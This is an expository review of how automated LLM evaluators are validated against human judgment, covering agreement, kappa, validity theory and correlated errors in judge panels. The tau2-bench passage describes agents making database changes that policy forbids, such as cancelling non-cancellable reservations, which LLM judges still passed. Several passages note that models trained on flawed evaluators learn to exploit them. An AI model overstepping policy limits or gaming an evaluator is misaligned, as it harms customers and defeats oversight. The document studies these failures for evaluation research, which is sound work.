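# Validating automated evaluators against blinded human judgment

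## Automated evaluators, agreement and validity

An automated evaluator is a program that scores or compares the outputs of an AI system in place of a person. Most current ones are large language models (LLMs) that receive an output and instructions and return a verdict. Developers turned to them because human ratings are slow and costly to collect. Their verdicts may not reflect the quality that people care about. The usual evidence that they do is some form of agreement, whether with the evaluator's own verdicts on a second run, with other evaluators, or with human raters. These levels of agreement can differ widely for the same evaluator.

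In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured how much evaluators disagree on tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent talks with a simulated customer and uses software tools to read and change a company's database. A written policy sets out which changes the agent may make. Im ran agents through 90 airline and retail tasks, 24 times each. This gave 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer request from start to finish, and Im scored every episode in four ways.

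Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database state and the agent's actions with the task's stored correct answer. The LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, receives the transcript and the log of tool calls and returns pass or fail with a reason. It receives neither the stored answer nor the policy, as is common in live services, where no stored answer exists. A policy-aware judge uses the same model and prompt, with the policy document added. The boundary evaluator uses no model. It checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred, and it fails the episode if the two don't match.

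Im called the judge twice on each episode, and it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. In a typical disagreement, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode.

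This does not show which method was right, because a stored answer can also be wrong. Two annotators therefore labelled 120 of the episodes by hand, without seeing the stored answers, any evaluator's verdict or the name of the model behind the agent. They confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a change the policy forbade.

| Scoring method | What it receives | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
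|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | Correct final state and required actions | 0.82 | 0 |
| LLM judge | Transcript and tool-call log | 0.58 | 11 |
| Policy-aware judge | The same, plus the policy | 0.62 | 11 |
| Boundary evaluator | Whether a change was due and whether one occurred | 0.77 | 0 |

The judge's 0.58 looks worse still beside a rule that passes every episode, which would have scored 0.57.

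Because gpt-4.1-mini is a small, older model, Im also gave the 120 labelled episodes to gpt-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model. Agreement with people on task correctness rose to 0.74, but the stronger model still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy document to its prompt made it stricter but no better at telling correct episodes from incorrect ones. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found correct in every respect.

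The contrast between 98.2% and 56.2% does not depend on the study's limits. One annotator was Im and the other was a colleague at the same company, all the judges came from one vendor, and 11 cases is a small sample. The boundary evaluator also had an advantage over the judges because its input included whether the task called for a change.

### Judges, verifiers and reward models

Three kinds of automated evaluator recur in the literature, and their names overlap. A judge gives an overall verdict on an output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists its inputs as the item or items under evaluation, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, label or ranking, often with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Some judges grade one answer at a time, and others choose the better of two.

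A verifier has the narrower job of deciding whether an answer is correct or matches the evidence. It need not be a language model. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses four kinds: a program that checks for an exact match with the reference answer, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a set of tests that code must pass, and a small language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer and returns yes or no. The same checks supply rewards during training and measure correctness afterwards, so a systematic fault in one would distort the training and also hide that distortion in the later measurements.

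A reward model is an evaluator whose scores are used to train another model to produce higher-scoring outputs. In the usual form, as *JudgeBench* (2024) describes it, the reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score is preferred.

One program can fill several of these roles. An ordinary judge returns its single most probable score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks. They instead averaged all the scores on a 20-point scale, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that puts 60% on a score of 14 and 40% on 15 then returns 14.4 rather than 14. This raised the share of pairs in which the correct solution got the higher score from 73.1% to 77.5%. They also used the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions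 and to reward simulated robots during training. Those robots learned with about 1.8 times the sample efficiency of robots that received only a sparse reward.

Scores from automated evaluators are used mainly for leaderboards, release decisions and training. For its leaderboard, *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, has an LLM judge grade 90 of its 100 tasks, because simple string checks can't grade free-form output such as a note or a reply. Im advises companies not to base a product release decision on an unvalidated judge score alone. Errors do the most harm in training, because the trained model can learn to produce whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards.

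The case for trusting LLM judges goes back largely to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with the votes of 58 raters, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of votes, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%. The standard argument for using an LLM judge became that it agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

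### Reliability and validity

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and their vocabulary fits automated evaluators well. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Validity is how well a measurement reflects the property it is meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link low reliability to random error, which makes results vary from run to run, and low validity to systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction every time. Repeating the measurement therefore doesn't reveal systematic error.

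Repeated scoring helps only up to a point, because averaging cancels only random error. When Kwok and colleagues averaged sixteen runs of their evaluator instead of using one, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.4%. The tau2-bench judge had almost no random error, so it would still have marked most of the forbidden changes as passes even if Im had called it a hundred times per episode.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that both reliability and validity require two measurements to agree. The methods should be as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Because similarity comes in degrees, the two concepts lie on a continuum.

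Campbell and Fiske argue that any test score depends partly on the trait being measured and partly on the method used to measure it. They call the method's contribution method variance. Because of it, two tests that use the same method can agree even if they measure different traits. To separate the two influences, they propose measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating all the correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

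Published tests often failed this requirement badly. In data from 1934 that they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings were reliable, at 0.82 for courtesy. But peer-rated courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer-rated honesty and only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test. The classmates seem to have been rating mostly a general impression of each child. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and an LLM judge that gives high marks for accuracy to any fluent answer would show the same effect.

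The continuum helps sort the evidence for LLM judges. Two calls to one model with one prompt are about as similar as two methods can be. Two models from different companies, given the same instructions and transcript, are somewhat less similar. A model and a person are less similar still, as are a model and a check of the final database. In the crowd-sourced votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, three LLM judges agreed with one another on 94–96% of untied comparisons and with people on 83–87%. Agreement was lower between the less similar methods, as Campbell and Fiske would have predicted. One possible reason is shared error, a mistake or preference that several judges have in common.

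Current benchmarks still rely on agreement between automated judges. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research ability in AI agents, compares 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts from a DeepSeek judge with those from a Qwen judge on the same items. The verdicts match on about 93% of items, and the paper leaves collecting independent human labels as the next step. This agreement shows that swapping one judge for the other would change few verdicts, but it is weak evidence that either judge is right.

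Human judgments can be wrong, which complicates using them to validate an evaluator. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this problem. When an investigator has a criterion that settles the matter, such as later job performance for a hiring test, validation means checking whether the test predicts it. Often no available criterion fully defines the property, as with anxiety in psychology or good prose in the evaluation of AI. In such cases, Cronbach and Meehl look for construct validity, which they establish from a pattern of results. The test should correlate with what the theory of the property predicts but not with what rival explanations predict.

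"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical test for "compulsive rigidity" that investigators check against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may sample the trait just as well as that observation does, so it is arbitrary to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard for judging the test. Some contemporaries disagreed. The paper quotes the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who held that to claim a test measures anything beyond a specific criterion "is pure speculation".

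People who rate AI output, like psychiatrists, can disagree with one another. Im's two annotators used the same policy document, but at first they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65% of episodes. Chehbouni and colleagues show that some studies of LLM judges also apply human standards loosely. In SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side. Later papers tested LLM judges against those ratings but used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and either wrote their own definitions of fluency or gave none.

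Disagreement with human raters is not enough to conclude that an evaluator is probably better than they are, or that human judgment is dispensable. Cronbach and Meehl accept that a measure can become more trusted than the criterion it was first checked against, and their example is the thermometer. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly followed how hot things felt, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. That greater trust is justified because different observers read the thermometer alike, it gave nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. A developer who claims that a judge is better than its human raters needs evidence of that kind.

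### Raw agreement, correlation and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Correlation ignores differences in level. A judge that scores every essay exactly one point above the human mark correlates perfectly with the human rater but never agrees with them. A milder version of this appears in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), where a Qwen and a Gemini judge scored 2,070 agent runs. On two of the measures, their scores correlated strongly but differed in level. The choice of judge affected the absolute scores more than the ranking of the systems. Such a difference can leave a ranking unchanged but may change the outcome of a release rule such as "ship if the score exceeds 0.8".

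Raw agreement has a different weakness. Suppose people and an automated judge each grade the same 200 items, and the people pass 170 while the judge passes 180.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| People fail | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The evaluator and the people agree on 160 + 10 = 170 items, so raw agreement is 0.85. A program that passes every item without examining it would also agree with the people on 170 items and score 0.85.

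In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for this, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review along with its many descendants. Cohen's kappa starts from the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but handed out verdicts without regard to the items. Here both would pass an item with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so chance agreement is 0.78. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

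kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The program that passes everything gets 0. The judge's kappa of 0.32 is consistent with the table, where the judge failed only 10 of the 30 items that people failed.

The same calculation gives a worse result for Im's counts. The judge passed 95.6% of episodes and native scoring passed 53.4%, so they would agree on about 53% by chance alone. They actually agreed on 56.2%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.07. Correcting for chance also lowers the judge's agreement with itself a little, to a kappa of about 0.8, because two calls that each pass nearly 95% of episodes would match about 90% of the time by chance.

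Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of passes and failures. After agreeing poorly on policy compliance in the first round, Im's annotators met to settle the criterion and then labelled the episodes again. Raw agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 0.49 to 0.63 and offset the gain in raw agreement.

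Sampling also changes the mix of passes and failures. The *ShellBench* annotators, who did not see the judge's verdicts, agreed with the judge on 89.9% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. In the worked case, raw agreement was only five points lower, but kappa was 0.32. The difference in kappa is partly because the annotators marked 27% of the decisions in the *ShellBench* sample as failures, compared with 15% in the worked case. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the four counts used to calculate it.

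In a sound validation of an automated judge, the team first defines the intended quality and chooses people able to recognise it. Those people compare items without knowing which system produced each one, while someone outside the comparison keeps the answer key sealed. The team then runs controls, removing information from the judge's input and building pairs of items that differ only in the quality under test. Before anyone opens the key, the team writes down which results would count as failure. It then compares the judge's judgments with the people's, and tests the judge again once its scores are used to train or select models.

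## Why judges can agree without measuring the intended quality

Two judges agree when the same things raise and lower their scores. The intended quality may be one of those things, but so may length, polish or a confident tone, and the scores alone don't show which is responsible.

### A model with one shared feature

Suppose that every judge scores an item by the rule

score = aQ + bS + noise

Here Q is the intended quality, such as the accuracy of an answer. S is a feature unrelated to Q that also affects every judge's score, such as polished prose. Each judge's noise is unrelated to Q, S and the other judges' noise. Q, S and the total score each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the noise has a variance of 1 − a² − b².

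On this scale, the correlation between two quantities is the average of their product. The product of two judges' scores is a²Q² + b²S² plus cross terms, which average to zero because they pair unrelated quantities. Q² and S² each average to 1, so the correlation between the judges is a² + b². The product of one judge's score and Q averages to a, which is that judge's correlation with quality.

One group of judges responds mostly to polish (a = 0.3, b = 0.8), and another responds only to accuracy (a = 0.854, b = 0).

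| Correlation | Polish judges | Accuracy judges |
|---|---|---|
| Between two judges | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| One judge with quality | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average of 3 judges with quality | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Average of 9 judges with quality | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Average of endless judges with quality | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Between two separate panels of 9 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Averaging the judges' scores removes the noise and leaves aQ + bS, which correlates with quality at a / √(a² + b²). For the polish judges that is 0.3 / 0.854, or 0.35, and adding more judges cannot raise it. Larger panels also make the fault harder to notice, because two panels of nine polish judges would agree almost perfectly while tracking accuracy hardly better than a single judge does.

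Agreement still puts an upper limit on validity. Because b² can't be negative, a can't exceed the square root of the judge-judge correlation, so judges that correlate at 0.25 correlate with quality at 0.5 at most. Low agreement is therefore a warning sign, at least among interchangeable judges (one excellent judge may correlate poorly with several bad ones). But high agreement doesn't guarantee even a positive correlation with quality. With a = −0.3 and b = 0.8, the judges correlate at 0.73 but tend to give better items lower scores.

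*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It treats each judge's score as the true quality plus an error. If any amount that varies between responses is added to the quality and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two situations. Separating quality from shared error requires an outside reference, such as human verdicts or an exact check, or an added assumption about how the errors are structured.

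The analysis also explains why disagreement within a panel is a poor sign that its average score is wrong. Disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging reduces those, so the average can be sound even when the judges disagree a lot. An error that all the judges share doesn't create disagreement, so they can agree closely even when that error is large.

Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the anchor labels looks the same as error shared by all the judges, because every judge differs from a faulty label in the same direction. Measuring against noisy labels therefore somewhat overstates the judges' shared error. Using two anchors with independent errors solves this problem in principle, most credibly when the anchors work by different mechanisms. A stronger language model used as the only anchor has unknown errors of its own.

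### What the agreement triple adds

If people have rated the same items as the judges, researchers can measure three kinds of agreement: between judges, between judges and people, and between people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) call these the agreement triple in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They studied 15 base models and 27 variants that they trained, prompted or calibrated, using two question-and-answer benchmarks in Indian languages.

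The full triples come from one of the benchmarks, in which five judges and three human raters scored the same 1,182 answers in eight languages about health, finance and everyday life. Two of the criteria were subjective, namely whether the language was acceptable and whether the answer contained hallucinations (invented content). The third, task quality, had constraints that a rater could verify. Each correlation below compares one rater or judge with one other, because an average of several raters would have given the judges an easier target.

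| Criterion | Judge-judge | Judge-human | Human-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people reached only 58% and 66% of the human-human level, compared with 88% for task quality. Comparing only agreement among judges with agreement among people could therefore wrongly suggest that the judges were as good as people.

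The shared-feature model can roughly estimate how much of the judges' common variation comes from the quality, if the quality is the only thing the human raters share. Under that assumption, dividing the judge-human correlation by the square root of the product of the judge-judge and human-human correlations gives a / √(a² + b²), the validity of an endless panel of judges. This is about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. Squaring these figures gives the share that comes from the quality, which is roughly a third, just under a half and 70%, respectively. The assumption is strong, because raters from the same community can also share irrelevant tastes.

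Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the judges' scores in groups of one to five, to see whether a panel would do better. They compared each average, and one held-out human rater, with the mean of the other two raters. They report the results as angles between sets of scores, which convert to the following correlations.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Endless judges (extrapolated) | Held-out person |
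|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Two judges together did better than a person on task quality. On the subjective criteria, each added judge helped less than the one before, and the curve levelled off below the human level, as the model predicts when judges share an error. The shortfall on hallucinations deserves little weight because it is under one degree and depends on an extrapolation from five judges. The shortfall on linguistic acceptability is clearer, and more striking because an average of many judges is being compared with a single person.

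Training did not close the gap either. On the second benchmark, which covers community health, Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human ratings. Before training, the models' scores varied only about a third as much as the human scores. Afterwards they varied slightly more than the human scores, but their correlation with those scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Most of the structured change spread the models' scores further apart in the same order as before, and at most 3.5% of the total change moved them toward the human scores. Putting human-rated examples in the prompt of an already trained model worked best, with a correlation of 0.18, but they tried this on only one model.

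The health result is weaker evidence than the triples. Its labels come from 15 annotators whom the data do not identify individually, so nobody can calculate how well they agreed. Noise in the labels may explain some of the low correlation. The gap on the first benchmark was large in Bengali but almost absent in Telugu. The contrast between subjective and checkable criteria is also based on only one checkable criterion.

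On individual health items, the judges scored medical completeness, while the human raters also considered whether a patient could afford to follow the advice, could get care from local institutions and would feel reassured. This suggests the judges may have been missing these other considerations.

### The effective number of judges

Many evaluation teams use panels because of an argument that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the panel grows. Nine independent judges that are each right 68% of the time would almost never all be wrong.

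Kohli (2026) tested whether judges err independently in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. In the main test, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each item has 100 human labels, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. A record of 1,000 ones and zeros shows which items each judge got wrong, and φ is the average correlation between pairs of these records.

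The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. If the errors correlate at φ, averaging divides it only by k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for survey samples in 1965. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which gives

effective judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

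The first five judges are already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

Kohli repeated the analysis on three other tasks. For each task, Kohli used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority vote would have been if each judge had kept the same error rate but the judges had made their errors independently.

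| Task | Effective judges (of 9) | Majority vote | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choice between two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choice between two AI responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main task, all nine judges gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those shared answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong.

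Better ways of combining the votes barely helped. One standard method estimates each judge's error pattern without an answer key, and another uses the key to give more weight to judges that were accurate on other items. Neither recovered more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would achieve on any task. Changing the prompt wording, label order or randomness of the judges' output left the effective number of independent judges between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

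Hard or ambiguous items do not seem to account for most of the judges' shared errors, although Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Such items can add to the count, because when people split 52 to 48, a panel that unanimously picks the minority label is marked wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Grouping items by difficulty also explained little of the accuracy gap. Human labels were more independent, and Kohli estimates that ten of them carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

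Figures for other panels are similar. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines juries made of repeated calls to one model. Their errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for a Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.95, even a very large jury amounts to only slightly more than one effective vote.

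The formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies it to a pool of 13 judges using the correlation between their scores instead, and obtains at most 2.0 effective judges on two datasets and 1.4 on a third. But scores also correlate when judges respond to the same real differences in quality. The accuracy judges in the model above share no error, yet their scores correlate at 0.73, so this method would count even an infinitely large panel of them as 1.4 judges. Like agreement, an effective number calculated from scores alone can't distinguish shared errors from shared accuracy, so measuring correlated errors requires an answer key.

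### How often errors coincide

Two judges with correlated errors tend to fail on the same items, but they can still give different wrong answers when a question has several. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, for every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

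On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

Random choice sets a low baseline for shared errors, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and two models that err independently will often choose the same one. If one wrong option attracts 60% of each model's errors and the other two attract 30% and 10%, independent errors coincide 46% of the time, compared with 33% under random choice. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct answers look like a shared error.

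*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Because LLM judges reason before they answer and Jev does not, one might expect them to make mistakes in different places.

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated items, such as essays and dialogues, and checked the LLM judges' verdicts on the same 84 items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of 252 verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. This baseline accounts for a general tendency to mark low, and the excess over it is too large to be explained by shared strictness. Disagreement among the human raters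 may explain part of the excess, because most of these errors were on items where the raters had split. The excess was smaller for a second model of Jev's type, whose wrong answers the judges repeated in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

For someone who relies on two judges, the practical danger is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and split its rate into two parts. If the judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, then

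false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The rate at which two judges both accept a false claim is the overlap that independent errors would produce plus the extra overlap from correlation. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the less accurate judge makes every error that the better one makes.

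Replacing one judge with a model from another family may do little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets of true and false claims. They read each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another kind, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

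Accuracy made a larger difference. Reading the first kind of probe instead of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, and nearly all of the drop came from the first term. The probes made fewer errors, but those errors were no more independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels by giving two models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because it adds the assumption that exactly one statement in each pair is true. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the check could certify 2% to 11% as false. It can't detect errors where both models accept the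 false statement and reject the true one, because without labels these look the same as correct answers.

### Where shared errors come from

The best-supported explanation for why judges share errors is that their models have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. The *SynthAVE* judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Afrin and Shihab also cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in which ensembles of reward models worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in the fine-tuning. Even so, every member shared some failures. These experiments are stronger evidence than comparisons of existing models because they varied how the models were made.

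Shared ancestry leaves most of the correlation between judges unexplained. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies, and the top pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. Kim and colleagues found that errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. One possible reason is that accurate models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors would be on questions with misleading cues or a faulty answer key, which affect every model alike.

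Researchers most often attribute agreement between judges to overlapping training data, which is plausible. Companies train on much of the same public text and then adjust their models by similar methods toward similar preferences. That could give models from different companies the same factual misconceptions and the same taste for fluent, thorough, confident prose. But most companies do not disclose their training data, and these studies measure correlations in finished models without changing what the models learned from. Two details suggest that shared training data contributes, though neither isolates it as the cause. In *RoPoLL*, judges correlated at 0.71 on a dataset whose reference labels came from GPT-4, and at 0.49 on two datasets with human labels. The second decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested had learned partly from labels written by an OpenAI model, and one of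 the three judges came from a sibling tier of that OpenAI model.

Some of the errors that judges share may come from their instructions. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, human raters placed 36% of their ratings of English learners' essays at the top two levels, while Jev and the three LLM judges placed at most 4% there. The raters may have followed conventions about how good a learner's essay must be to earn a high mark, and the judges' instructions may have omitted them. Rao and Callison-Burch also list literal reading, shared training, reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among raters as possible causes, and say their data can't separate them. They propose giving the same instructions to untrained human readers. If those readers also gave marks that were too low, the instructions would be the problem, and describing the quality better might help more than changing the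 model.

A common prompt could produce a similar effect, since every judge's instructions then omit the same things. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the judges' errors independent. Kohli's rewording test is evidence against the prompt being the main cause, but all nine judges received the same new wording each time, so the prompt was still shared.

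### The case for judge panels

Averaging a panel's scores still helps in that, even when the judges' errors are correlated, the squared error of the mean score is never larger than the average of the judges' individual squared errors. It is harder for the mean score to be more accurate than the best judge.

Suppose three judges have error variances of 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67. If their errors are independent, the error variance of the panel's mean is 0.56, well below that of the best judge. If the errors correlate at 0.6, it is 1.20. That is still below the judges' average variance but above the best judge's, because the two weaker judges add more error than they cancel.

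*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels. It compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. For three sets of factual questions, human annotators had decided whether each answer contained the reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa.

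| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 and beat it on every set. Its ranking of chatbots also had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from public votes, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge.

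Kohli reconciles the two studies by noting that Verga and colleagues compare panels with the average judge, while the nine-judge study compares them with the best. This understates Verga and colleagues' result, because their panel beat every individual judge on two of the three question sets and on the chatbot ranking. However, its margins over the best judge on those two question sets were only 0.014 and 0.004, and on the third, HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better. GPT-4 was also a weaker baseline than it appeared, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

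Later results differ on whether a panel beats its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its members with only 2.6 effective votes, so a panel can be useful even when that number is low. Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which a jury was significantly more accurate than its best judge. As in the example with three judges, the outcome probably depends on how unequal the members are as well as on how strongly their errors correlate.

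A panel of judges is a reasonable hedge for a team with no human labels, because the team can't know which judge is best, and the best one may change from task to task, as it did for Verga and colleagues. A panel also dilutes any one judge's bias toward particular models. On a set of multi-step questions, the panel's departures from human scores varied less from model to model than any single judge's, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points against 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On another set, each judge overrated its own model's answers more than any other judge did. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect on Helm, where using a model as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company. A team that has labels should test the best single judge against the panel before paying for nine judges.

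### When consensus carries information

Agreement between judges is some evidence that their verdict on an item is right. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the rest. If people can check only some verdicts, the split ones are a sensible place to start, because when two judges disagree about a fact, at least one is wrong. But it is a mistake to treat unanimous verdicts as settled, since 9.1% of them were wrong in this test.

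How strongly agreement indicates correctness depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from models of the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each run. Agreement here means a model's agreement with itself. It correlated with correctness at 0.31 to 0.59 on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and at 0.20 to 0.38 on four-option science questions. Two wrong answers are much more likely to match by chance with four options than with a thousand. A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in only one way, so two judges that err on the same item must agree.

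Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also less informative when the model is consistent on nearly every question. GPT-4.1, the largest model in Ding's study, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate overall, so its agreement was more informative.

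*JuryProbe* (2026) measures how far a panel's consensus on factual claims can be trusted before relying on it. It tests whether the panel's members miss the same deliberately corrupted claims. Where the risk of shared misses is high, it also uses evidence to check the claims the panel accepts.

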